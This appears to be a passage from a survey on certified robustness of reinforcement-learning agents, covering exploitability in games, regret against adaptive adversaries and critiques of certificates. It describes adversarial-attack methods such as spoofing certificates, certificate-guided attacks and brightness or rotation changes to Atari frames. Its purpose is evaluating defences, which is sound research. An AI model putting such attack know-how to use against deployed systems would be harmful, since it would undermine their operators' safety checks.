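Certificates for observations and dynamics put a numerical limit on the attacker, such as a largest pixel change or a range of friction, but these limits don't describe an opponent in a game. In two-player Pong, the opponent cannot tamper with the agent's pixels or the ball's physics, but can make any legal move, including moves that no sensible player would try. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs and simulated robots with opponents trained to make such moves. On the game-theoretic view, such an attacker has a goal and a full range of actions, so the right guarantee is a lower bound on the agent's expected result against any opponent.

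### The value of a game and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $v(\pi,\mu)$ be the agent's expected result when it plays policy $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\mu$. The value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_\mu v(\pi,\mu)=\min_\mu\max_\pi v(\pi,\mu)$$

The first expression is the highest floor the agent can guarantee, and the second is the lowest ceiling the opponent can impose. In finite games the two are equal, provided that both players may randomise. A policy that attains the highest floor is a minimax policy. The exploitability of any other policy is the distance between its own floor and the value:

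$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_\mu v(\pi,\mu)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the minimax policy plays each move a third of the time. Suppose an agent plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the agent loses 0.1 points per game on average. The agent breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock and gains 0.1 against one who always plays scissors. Any other opponent strategy is a mixture of these three, so it can't do better than always playing paper. The exploitability is therefore 0.1.

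The floor holds even if the opponent knows the three probabilities and remembers every earlier game. The minimum in the definition already covers an opponent with full knowledge of the policy. Memory doesn't help either, because the agent makes a fresh random choice each time, so its expected result in the next game is at least −0.1 whatever has happened before. Over 1,000 games, its expected total is at least −100. Bad luck can make the actual total lower, but a standard inequality shows that it stays above about −177 with 95% probability. As with policy smoothing, the current random draw has to be secret, because an opponent who could predict it would win every game.

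A minimax policy is safe but often wins less than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) found that in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research, a nearly minimax strategy won only 30% of what was available from a weak learned agent.

An agent can recover some of this by accepting a slightly lower floor. If it plays paper with probability 0.4 and the other moves with 0.3 each, it gains 0.1 per game against an opponent who always plays rock and risks losing at most 0.1 against anyone else. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies this idea to poker. Before each hand, the agent computes a bound on its own exploitability and departs from safe play only as far as a set limit allows. Its expected loss per hand then stays within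 the limit against every opponent, including one who knows the agent's full current strategy when choosing their own. In a stress test, an opponent who played the best response on every hand drove the agent's loss to the limit, so the guarantee had no slack. Simply mixing safe play with the best response to a model of the opponent is much riskier, because that best response can be extremely exploitable.

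### Certificates for games too large to search

Computing exploitability exactly means finding the opponent's best response, which normally requires a pass through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$.

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that a certificate can cover only part of the game tree. They cut off some branches and replace each with a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs inside it. The certificate consists of this partial tree and a strategy for each player. To check it, one computes the worst result of the agent's strategy with every missing branch at its lower bound, and the best result anyone could get against the opponent's strategy with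 every missing branch at its upper bound. The game's value lies between these two results, so the agent's exploitability is at most the gap between them. The check takes time proportional to the size of the partial tree.

Suppose the agent first moves left or right. After left, the opponent picks between endings worth 3 and 5 to the agent. After right, the opponent picks between an ending worth 2 and a long continuation worth anything from −10 to 10. The agent guarantees itself at least 3 by moving left. The opponent limits the agent to at most 3 by answering left with 3 and right with 2. The gap between these bounds is zero, and establishing them doesn't require examining the long continuation.

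In games without chance or hidden information, where the players alternate, a certificate can be much smaller than the game tree. With the best search order, a regular tree with a trillion endings needs a certificate with only about a million endings. Hidden information can remove this saving. Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample is repeated matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Only one player learns what the other showed. Any good certificate for this game has to include nearly the whole tree.

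Practical games fall in between. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm starts with an empty tree, finds where both players would go if they were optimistic about the missing branches, expands those branches, and repeats until the gap closes. For the largest version of Leduc poker they tried, it proved an exploitability of zero after exploring 9.4% of about 3.6 million positions. The full game is infinite because players may keep raising, so that total leaves out most of it, but the search never had to go past 12 raises in a row. In a bidding game with hidden bids, the algorithm explored 13.3% of about 2 million positions, compared with 1.1% when the bids were open.

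These certificates cover strategies that the algorithm computed. To certify a given neural network, an analyst could fix the network's move probabilities throughout the partial tree and compute the worst case. But a network that samples its moves usually gives every legal move some probability, so each branch missing from the tree would weaken the bound a little. The largest game in the experiments also had only 8.5 million positions, far fewer than Go has.

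### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

The usual substitute in large games is to freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. The fixed policy is then part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response. Whatever the trained opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability. This method can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't certify that there is none, because a certificate needs an upper bound.

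The gap between the exploitability that a trained opponent finds and the true value can be large even for very simple agents. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent, aided by tree search, against a no-limit poker player that calls every bet. The opponent found only 69% of the player's true exploitability, which they could calculate by hand. In chess, the same method learned to beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 steps but not agents that had trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that the opponent never won a game against those agents and so had no successes to learn from, and they do not conclude that the agents were safe. In Go, the method always found an exploit, though it took longer when the agent searched more deeply.

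Exploitability is also a crude measure for agents like these, because it measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two can be distinguished by how much training an opponent needs to beat them, but that difference doesn't matter against an attacker with enough computing power to find the losing line.

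### Where the floor disappears or is too low

A certificate of exploitability covers every opponent who plays within the game as specified, but not a Go player who tampers with the image of the board or a trader who uses an order type missing from the simulator. Zhang and Sandholm's method works with a game available only as a simulator, provided the simulator gives correct payoff bounds. If the probabilities of chance events are estimates, the guarantee becomes approximate and holds only with a stated confidence.

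In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, so the agent can expect at least its equilibrium result whatever the opponent does. This guarantee can fail when there is a third player. Suppose three players each choose one of two sides, and anyone alone on a side gives 1 point to each of the others. If all three toss coins, each expects 0 and none can gain by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the other two secretly agree on a random side each time, the agent is alone half the time and loses 1 point per game on average, and no policy can prevent this.

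When players' interests only partly conflict, a policy still has a guaranteed minimum payoff, but it may be useless. If a self-driving car treats all other drivers as a single opponent willing to ram it, the best result it can guarantee on a public road is a crash. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), a player who always defects is sure of at least 0.2 per round, while two players who follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each. A player who insists on the highest guaranteed minimum therefore gives up most of what cooperation offers. For teams of cooperating agents, researchers mostly measure robustness without proving guarantees. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao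 and colleagues, 2025) found in over 82,000 experiments that policies robust to one kind of disturbance may fail under another.

### A defence against an attacker with limited control

One way to raise the floor is to assume less about what the attacker controls. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who hijacks another agent in the same environment, such as a drone near an airport, but meets resistance. At each step the hijacked agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise its normal policy $\hat\pi$:

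$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot|s)=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)$$

With $\epsilon=1$ the attacker has full control. The attacker's only aim is to lower the victim's reward, so their contest is zero-sum, whatever the two agents originally wanted.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the victim loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound, like a similar one by Zhang and colleagues for false observations, is vacuous at $\gamma=0.99$ once $\epsilon$ reaches half a percent. A more direct count gives a tighter bound. The game runs exactly as it would without an attack until the attacker first gets control, so the reward at any step can fall only if the attacker has had control by then. For $\epsilon=1\%$, this limits the loss to about 50 out of a possible 100.

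The defence is a training method. Retraining a victim against one attacker tends to produce a policy that beats that attacker and loses to the next. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing an opponent who always plays paper might switch entirely to scissors, which raises its exploitability from 0.1 to 1. The opponent then switches to rock, the agent switches to paper, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

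The remedy is to let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the simplest version, the attacker computes a full best response before each small step by the victim. For example, the best response to the agent that plays rock 40% of the time is paper, so the agent moves 1 percentage point from rock to scissors. It now plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.39, 0.30 and 0.31, and its exploitability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.08. Because each step is small, the victim improves against its current worst opponent without opening up a large new weakness. In a version that needs less computation, both sides take gradient steps, but the attacker's are far larger. For a target accuracy of $\delta$, the theorem sets the victim's step size in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$. At $\delta=0.1$, ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large.

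Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable by any policy. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with $1/\delta$ and the size of the game. This is a strong result because gradient methods on such problems can easily get stuck at a poor local solution. It also covers attackers who remember the past, since an attacker facing a fixed victim is again solving an ordinary MDP.

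The theorem applies only to policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for each action in each state, and not to neural networks. It requires starting states that give the players a reasonable chance of reaching the rest of the game. Because the guarantee concerns an average, the last policy of a run could be worse than most of the others. The theorem also gives no figure for worst-case performance, so training could converge to the most robust policy available and that policy could still lose badly.

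In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, and training with full best responses gave the lowest exploitability. They also trained simulated sumo wrestlers, where exact calculation is impossible, so they measured robustness by training new attackers against the finished victims. Victims trained on two timescales were more robust than those trained by self-play and other common methods, but a better attacker might exist, which is also a weakness of the chess result of Timbers and colleagues. The case of several independent attackers remains open.

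### Agents that keep learning

So far we have assumed that the agent's policy is fixed. An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no single policy to certify, so theorists instead bound its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than some benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The traditional benchmark, external regret, compares the agent's total loss with that of the best single action, assuming that the opponent would have made the same moves anyway. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected that an adaptive opponent would have moved differently. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate, for example, external regret counts a missed gain in every round, because defecting against a cooperator gives a lower loss in that round. It leaves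 out the retaliation that would have followed.

Arora and colleagues therefore defined policy regret, which lets the opponent respond to the alternative. If $f_t$ gives the loss in round $t$ as a function of all the agent's actions $X_1,\dots,X_t$ so far, the policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

where $y$ is a single action played throughout.

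They then proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. The proof considers an agent with two actions, which must start with one of them at least half the time. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it knows which action that is. If the agent plays that action in the first round, the adversary makes it lose one point in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds the agent expects to lose at least 499.5 points, whereas it would have lost none by always playing the other action. Its external regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses.

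In a zero-sum game, a minimax policy still guarantees the value of the game against an adversary with unlimited memory. Low policy regret is a more ambitious goal because the agent has to do as well as the best fixed choice against this particular opponent, and it may lose the chance to do so while finding out which choice is best.

If the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the agent can recover from a bad start. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than $m$, so that actions from earlier batches affect only the beginning of each batch. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$.

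*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extended the analysis to games with states, where the opponent responds to the agent's recent policies.

| Opponent's behaviour | Policy regret after $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Can grow in proportion to $T$ |
| Limited memory, but the rule for responding changes over time | Can take exponentially many episodes to bring down |
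| Limited memory and a fixed but arbitrary rule | Can grow in proportion to $T$ until $T$ reaches the number of possible policies |
| Limited memory and a fixed, consistent rule | Grows as $\sqrt T$ |

The third row is nearly as bad as the first. A game with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about a quadrillion, and an arbitrary opponent can make the agent try them one by one. A consistent opponent responds the same way at a given state and step whenever the agent's policies agree there, so what the agent learns about one policy carries over to others.

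Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend this assumption as natural for opponents who pursue their own interests and are not simply malicious. That restriction is awkward for security, which is mainly concerned with malicious opponents. The assumption may also exclude good play, because the best shot in Pong depends on how the agent would return the next one, so a perfect opponent could respond differently to two policies that agree at the current moment. Even with consistency, the bound for the small game above is vacuous for tens of thousands of episodes, and millions are needed to bring the bound on the average shortfall down to a tenth of the maximum reward. The algorithms also search through every policy, which is impractical in larger games.

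One of their examples is more encouraging. If the opponent always plays the best response to the agent's current policy, policy regret is the agent's total shortfall from the value of the game. An existing algorithm keeps that shortfall to the order of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ games against any opponent, consistent or not. An agent can therefore learn to achieve the value of the game on average without knowing the game's dynamics in advance, although it may fall below that value in many individual games while learning.

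Later work relaxes some assumptions and shows that others are necessary. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains $\sqrt T$ regret when the agent sees only part of the state, and proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate. The agent keeps one policy for long stretches and drops it early if the data contradict the model behind it. The opponent's memory may be unlimited as long as it fades geometrically, but its responses must vary smoothly with the agent's policy. This excludes an attacker who abruptly switches tactics after a small change in that policy.

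Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that some limit on opponents' memory must be assumed in repeated games. Even one round of memory can be too much if it includes the opponent's own last move, because the opponent could punish a first action forever by repeating a particular move as a reminder to itself. Their algorithms therefore require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially, a condition that an agent cannot impose on an attacker.

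## The view that certificates do not amount to security

Supporters of the views described so far disagree about what to prove, but they all treat the proof as protection. In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept the theorems but argue that certificates may still provide "more security theater than actual security". The paper is mostly about image classifiers, and some of its arguments are weaker for policies.

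### A changed output and a wrong output

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different output, though researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree only if the current output is correct, which a deployed system can't check. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label with a constant vote share of 75%, so every image gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong.

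Policies that ignore their observations have the same defect. A Pong agent that always moves up would have a certificate on every frame and lose almost every point. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which compares training methods for agents that have to find routes without colliding, gives an example among trained policies. The policies smoothed only after training had the largest average certified radius, 0.207, but a low success rate even without an attack.

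This objection doesn't apply to a certificate on total reward, because such a certificate bounds the outcome. Policy smoothing derives its guarantee from the measured probability that the agent wins without an attack. For the agent that always moves up, that probability is close to zero, so the guaranteed probability of winning under attack is also close to zero.

For classifiers, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), a defence of certification by Mangal, Leino and colleagues, uses the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and can certify. The paper proves that accuracy under any attacker within the norm limit is at least this share, provided that changes of that size never alter the correct label. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at any radius, but with ten equally common classes it scores only 10% on this measure.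 The objection therefore holds against a radius quoted on its own, including the radius within which a policy's single action is certified not to change. A total-reward certificate, however, inherits any fault in the reward. If a delivery robot's reward counts parcels and ignores collisions, a proof of high reward gives no protection against collisions.

### Certificates for attacked inputs

An input that someone has already attacked can have a certificate too. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed how to produce such inputs on purpose. Their Shadow Attack ignores the norm limit and looks for a large change that still seems natural to a person. For each wrong label $\bar y$, it searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

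$$-L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,D(\delta)$$

$L$ is low when the network is confident of the wrong label. The other terms penalise shifts in the overall level of each colour ($C$), differences between neighbouring pixels ($TV$) and unequal changes to red, green and blue ($D$). The $\lambda$s set their weights. The resulting perturbation is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. To attack randomized smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged $L$ over 400 noisy copies, so that the network would give most copies the same wrong label and the certified radius would be large.

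| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

A large certified radius is poor evidence that an input is clean. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, attacked images had larger radii than natural ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly, but the attack there was limited to ten wrong labels to save time. Interval bounds were also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, they certified wrong labels for about 33% of attacked images and correct labels for only 28% to 29% of natural ones.

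All of these certificates are true. If a natural image has radius $R$ and its attacked version has radius $R'$, the two certified regions can't overlap, because the labels differ. So the perturbation must be at least $R+R'$, which for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ is about 1.12 on average. Mangal and colleagues conclude that if a defender expects perturbations of at most $\epsilon$ and accepts an output only if its certified radius is at least $\epsilon$, no attack within that limit can change an accepted output. Cullen and colleagues concede this, so the disagreement is about attackers who exceed the limit.

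Against such attackers, certificates for single actions are as easy to spoof as those for images. The attacker may not even need an optimisation method. Replaying a genuine frame from earlier in a Pong game, with the ball on the other side of the screen, could send the paddle the wrong way and still produce a normal certificate. Attackers can't spoof a total-reward certificate this way, because the defender computes it before deployment and the agent issues no certificates during play. For the same reason, the certificate can't help anyone notice an attack in progress.

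Cullen and colleagues argue that a certification method currently provides reliable information only when it fails to issue a certificate. Even that claim seems too strong, because bounds are often loose and a safe input may fail the check. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can also cause failures deliberately to make a system less useful. For example, if a car brakes whenever it can't certify its next action, an attacker can make it brake on a motorway.

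### Attacks guided by certificates

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used certificates to guide attacks. No successful attack exists within an image's certified radius, so their method moves directly to just beyond it. Once the method finds a misclassified image, that image's own certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every image within its radius. The method can therefore move almost that far back towards the original and still succeed. Repeating this step shrinks the perturbation further.

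On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, the attack succeeded on 91% of images, and on 87% of them it found the smallest perturbation of the five methods tested. Its median perturbation was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps. It also took about a quarter as long. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but the new attack succeeded on 63% of images and projected gradient descent on 82%. The medians count only successes, so the new attack's median may be lower partly because it failed on the harder images.

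The attack broke no certificates, since every successful perturbation was larger than the certified radius. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the certificates even if nobody publishes them. Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise releasing only the predicted label, because an attacker can reconstruct the radius from the class probabilities and the noise level.

An agent playing in public usually reveals only its actions, so its certificates are already confidential. Publishing a radius for each frame would show an attacker with a limited perturbation budget for the episode when a small perturbation is enough to change the agent's action. In Pong, though, Wu and colleagues found that the radius is lowest when the agent's moves hardly matter. A total-reward certificate gives a single figure for the whole task, so it doesn't show when to attack. This objection is a good reason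 to keep certificates confidential, but a weak reason to stop using them.

### The word "guaranteed"

The position paper's broadest concern is that a deployer who hears that a model has "guaranteed" robustness may see no need for other protections. Cullen and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics to hide individuals. Companies can advertise its formal guarantee even when it gives users little privacy in practice. The researchers accept that a partial defence is better than none, but fear that overselling it will divert effort from monitoring and other measures.

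People who hold this view cite no study of deployers who dropped protections because of a robustness certificate. Such evidence would be hard to find because few organisations use certified defences, as Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023. The worry that certificates will lead deployers to drop protections is still plausible for learned policies. Most readers of a headline about a "certified Pong agent" would not realise that the proof covers only one rally and perturbations too small to see.

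Cullen and colleagues want researchers to explain these limits to non-specialists and to work from real applications. They also pose six open questions:

1. How should a certificate feed into an organisation's other security checks, such as screening software and human operators?
2. What do users need in order to choose a method? Comparisons of time and memory across the main approaches are rare.
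3. How can tests reflect real use, when most papers rely on the same few image collections?
4. How can guarantees cover more attacks?
5. How can certification extend to other kinds of model, including those trained by reinforcement learning?
6. What would encourage developers to write secure code?

The fourth question is partly about norms, because an $\ell_2$ radius that covers a large change to one pixel covers only a tiny change to every pixel at once. The sixth is also a practical concern. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published certifier that let whoever supplied a model's initial weights obtain false certificates.

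### Who would keep to a small norm?

An older criticism is that real attackers may have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture to evade detection, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

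The argument is at least as strong for policies. An attacker with enough access to make Huang and colleagues' tiny perturbations could probably replace the whole frame. In some settings, though, an attacker has a reason to keep the changes small. If a drone raises an alarm whenever its satellite position differs from its other sensors by more than 2 metres, an attacker who fakes the satellite signal has to keep the difference within 2 metres to avoid detection. There may also be no attacker. Li and colleagues list sensor noise among the causes of false observations, and a worst-case proof covers such noise if it is bounded, though the proof is more cautious than random errors require.

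Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Defences that lower normal accuracy make this attack easier. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the others about how to weigh this loss of accuracy, and argued that the weight should depend on how often attackers are present. One defence broke even when attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

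The same calculation works for a policy. Suppose an undefended agent wins 99% of its games normally and none under attack, while a smoothed agent wins 95% normally and is guaranteed to win at least 74% under attack. The smoothed agent is sure to win more games overall if attacks occur in more than about 5% of them.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement. They add that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof, and that if a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both. But meeting this minimal requirement may achieve little. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for classifying handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks within its norm limit, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background pixels, with no limit on the changes.

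### Proofs compared with tests

The main argument for certificates is that testing is a weak alternative, because no matter how many attacks an agent withstands, the next one may succeed. This is why Mangal and colleagues see proofs as the way out of the cycle of attacks and patches. The position paper does not refute this argument.

Proofs should also make comparisons between training methods fairer, because the result doesn't depend on how well somebody tuned the attack. But it does depend on the method of proof, so a ranking by certificates may differ from a ranking by actual robustness. Zhang and colleagues' two SA-DQN agents, for example, did equally well under attack in Pong, although only one had certificates.

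Mangal and colleagues accept that loose bounds are a problem and recommend training the network together with its certifier. Certifying a finished network is much harder. Leading methods could take up to five minutes per image on a small network and still settled at most 80% of cases.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They reason that most inputs are clean, so running a network 2,000 times on each one is wasteful. Their method, ProxC, adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the output if its score is above a threshold. The guarantee is that, on average over future inputs, an attacker within the radius can get a changed output approved at most 5% of the time.

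To set the threshold, the defender runs the full certificate once on each of a few hundred clean inputs. Only inputs that fail the certificate can be falsely approved, so the defender raises the threshold until ProxC rarely approves them. Because an attack can make approval more likely, the target on clean inputs must be stricter than 5%. For a radius of 0.14 and $\sigma=0.5$, the formula behind policy smoothing gives a target of $\Phi(-1.645-0.28)$, or 2.7%.

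With these settings on ImageNet, ProxC approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Each check took one run of the network instead of 1,950. Including the runs that choose the label, the totals were 51 and 2,000. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for the full certificate. At 0.75, the target rate of false approvals would be 0.08%, which is unattainable with 500 calibration inputs. The method always counts one extra false approval as a safety margin, and one in 501 is 0.2%.

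Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate may be higher for a particular input or class, and that their guarantee assumes the attacker has no control over which clean inputs arrive. That assumption may be reasonable for the images and text they tested, but it fails in a game, because one wrong move can lead to positions unlike any of the defender's calibration frames. Even if the average error rate stayed at 5%, that would allow errors on 50 frames of a 1,000-frame game, enough to lose several rallies.

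A defender could avoid the problem by averaging over whole games instead of frames. Policy smoothing already does this, although its guarantee covers the win rate rather than the outcome of any particular game.

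## Whether real attacks stay inside the certified set

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small. Researchers have since built many attacks that ignore the usual limits, and some of them defeat policies that are otherwise very strong. These attacks don't refute any theorem, because a proof about perturbations up to a certain size doesn't cover larger ones or an opponent who perturbs nothing. Researchers disagree about how much of what a real attacker can do falls outside the proofs.

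### Blurred, rotated and brightened screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied simple photographic changes to the frames that Atari agents received. These included extra brightness and contrast, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, blur, a change of perspective and artefacts from heavy image compression. Making these changes requires no access to the agent's network. In Pong, rotating the screen by 3 degrees lowered an ordinary agent's score to −20.6, and shifting it two pixels along one axis and one along the other lowered the score to −21, the worst possible. An optimised attack that used the network lowered it to −20.8.

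Korkmaz also measured how different the altered frames look, using the internal activations of image networks, which track human judgements of similarity fairly well. By this measure, every photographic change was less visible than the optimised attack in Pong, James Bond and River Raid, but the blur was more visible than the attack in Bank Heist and Time Pilot.

This similarity measure can mislead in a game like Pong, where a few pixels carry most of the information. The blur replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it, which can erase a small object. On a frame shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball covers only one or two. If the blur erases the ball, the frame still scores as almost identical to the original, but no player could return the shot.

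All of these changes exceed the norm limit that certificates for observations assume, usually by a wide margin. The brightness setting for Pong multiplies each pixel value by 1.7 and adds 40, so a black pixel rises by 40 grey levels, while the action certificates for SA-DQN and RADIAL allowed a change of one level. Shifts also far exceed the limit for policy smoothing. A shift that changes 50 pixels by half the brightness range has an $\ell_2$ size of about 3.5 in a single frame, or $35\sigma$ at the usual Atari noise level of 0.1.

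Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that training for certified robustness leaves agents more fragile than ordinary training does. The evidence is mixed. At the strengths described above, nearly every agent in Pong and Bank Heist lost nearly all its reward regardless of how it had been trained, so the comparison shows little. The clearest exception supports robust training. In Bank Heist, the blur reduced the reward of a version of SA-DQN by 0.3% and that of the ordinary agent by 98%.

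The claim rests on tests that varied the strength of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness setting by between 3.1 and 20, the robustly trained policy's performance collapsed, while the ordinary policy's hardly fell. A rise of 3.1 grey levels is about three times the certified limit of 1/255, or one grey level, so an agent may fail completely just outside the region that its certificate covers. Korkmaz's explanation is that optimised attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them teaches the agent to resist fine detail but can make it more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. If that pattern holds generally, training for a certificate leaves an agent weaker against other kinds of change, but ten runs per result on a handful of games are not enough to establish this.

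A physical patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, goes further outside the norm limits. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers 1.4% of an 84 by 84 frame. Turning those pixels from black to white is a change with an $\ell_2$ size of 10 on one frame and 100 over a hundred frames. To cover that change with a budget of $\sigma$, policy smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of 100 on pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. A limit on the number of changed pixels would describe the sticker much better than a limit on the $\ell_2$ size of the change.

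A defender can choose a perturbation set other than a ball of pixel changes. For example, a rotation has one parameter, the angle, so a proof could cover all rotations of up to 3 degrees. That proof would still not cover a sticker or any other change the defender had not thought of.

### Attacks with a pattern over time

Some attacks that their inventors present as a new threat turn out to lie inside the certified set. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that the usual threat model lets an attacker blow the wind hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. Real disturbances change gradually. They therefore add a second limit to the usual one. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

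$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

Liang and colleagues tested defended agents on five simulated robots and trained new attackers against each agent. In most of the experiments, the gradual attack could change its perturbation by at most $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$ per step, so it needed ten steps to go from the largest perturbation in one direction to the largest in the opposite direction. An agent trained with WocaR, a leading defence, kept its balance under the standard attack but tended to fall to one side under the gradual one.

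A constant error can do more harm than an erratic one. The hovering drone corrects half of its measured position error at each step. If an attacker shifts the position reading by a constant 0.1 metres, the drone moves 0.1 metres off target. If the attacker reverses the shift at every step, the drone strays by only about 0.03 metres.

Every gradual attack is also a permitted standard attack, so the best gradual attack can't do more harm than the best standard one. Yet when Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on how quickly an attack could change, their attacks on the WocaR agent grew weaker. The less restricted attackers must therefore have missed the strongest attacks available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit made good attacks easier to find by narrowing the search. Missing the strongest attacks is a problem for anyone who measures robustness by testing, as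 Andam and colleagues also found.

A valid certificate that covers every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ at each step also covers those that change gradually. So does one with an episode budget of $B=\epsilon\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the number of steps and sizes are $\ell_2$ norms. Limiting how much the perturbation can change between steps doesn't reduce the budget needed, because an attacker can apply the same full-size perturbation at every step.

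Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, trains a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round, it finds an equilibrium mixture of each side's existing policies, then adds a new agent and a new attacker, each trained as a best response to the other side's mixture. Under gradual attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. The proof that this process approaches an equilibrium covers only finite episodes with a fixed number of discrete actions. The simulated robots used in the tests have continuous actions, so the tested agents have no certificate.

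In some of the same experiments, the attacks fall outside the set that observation certificates cover, because the attacker altered the robot's actions and not its observations. A barrier or Lyapunov certificate could include a bounded change to the action as one more disturbance.

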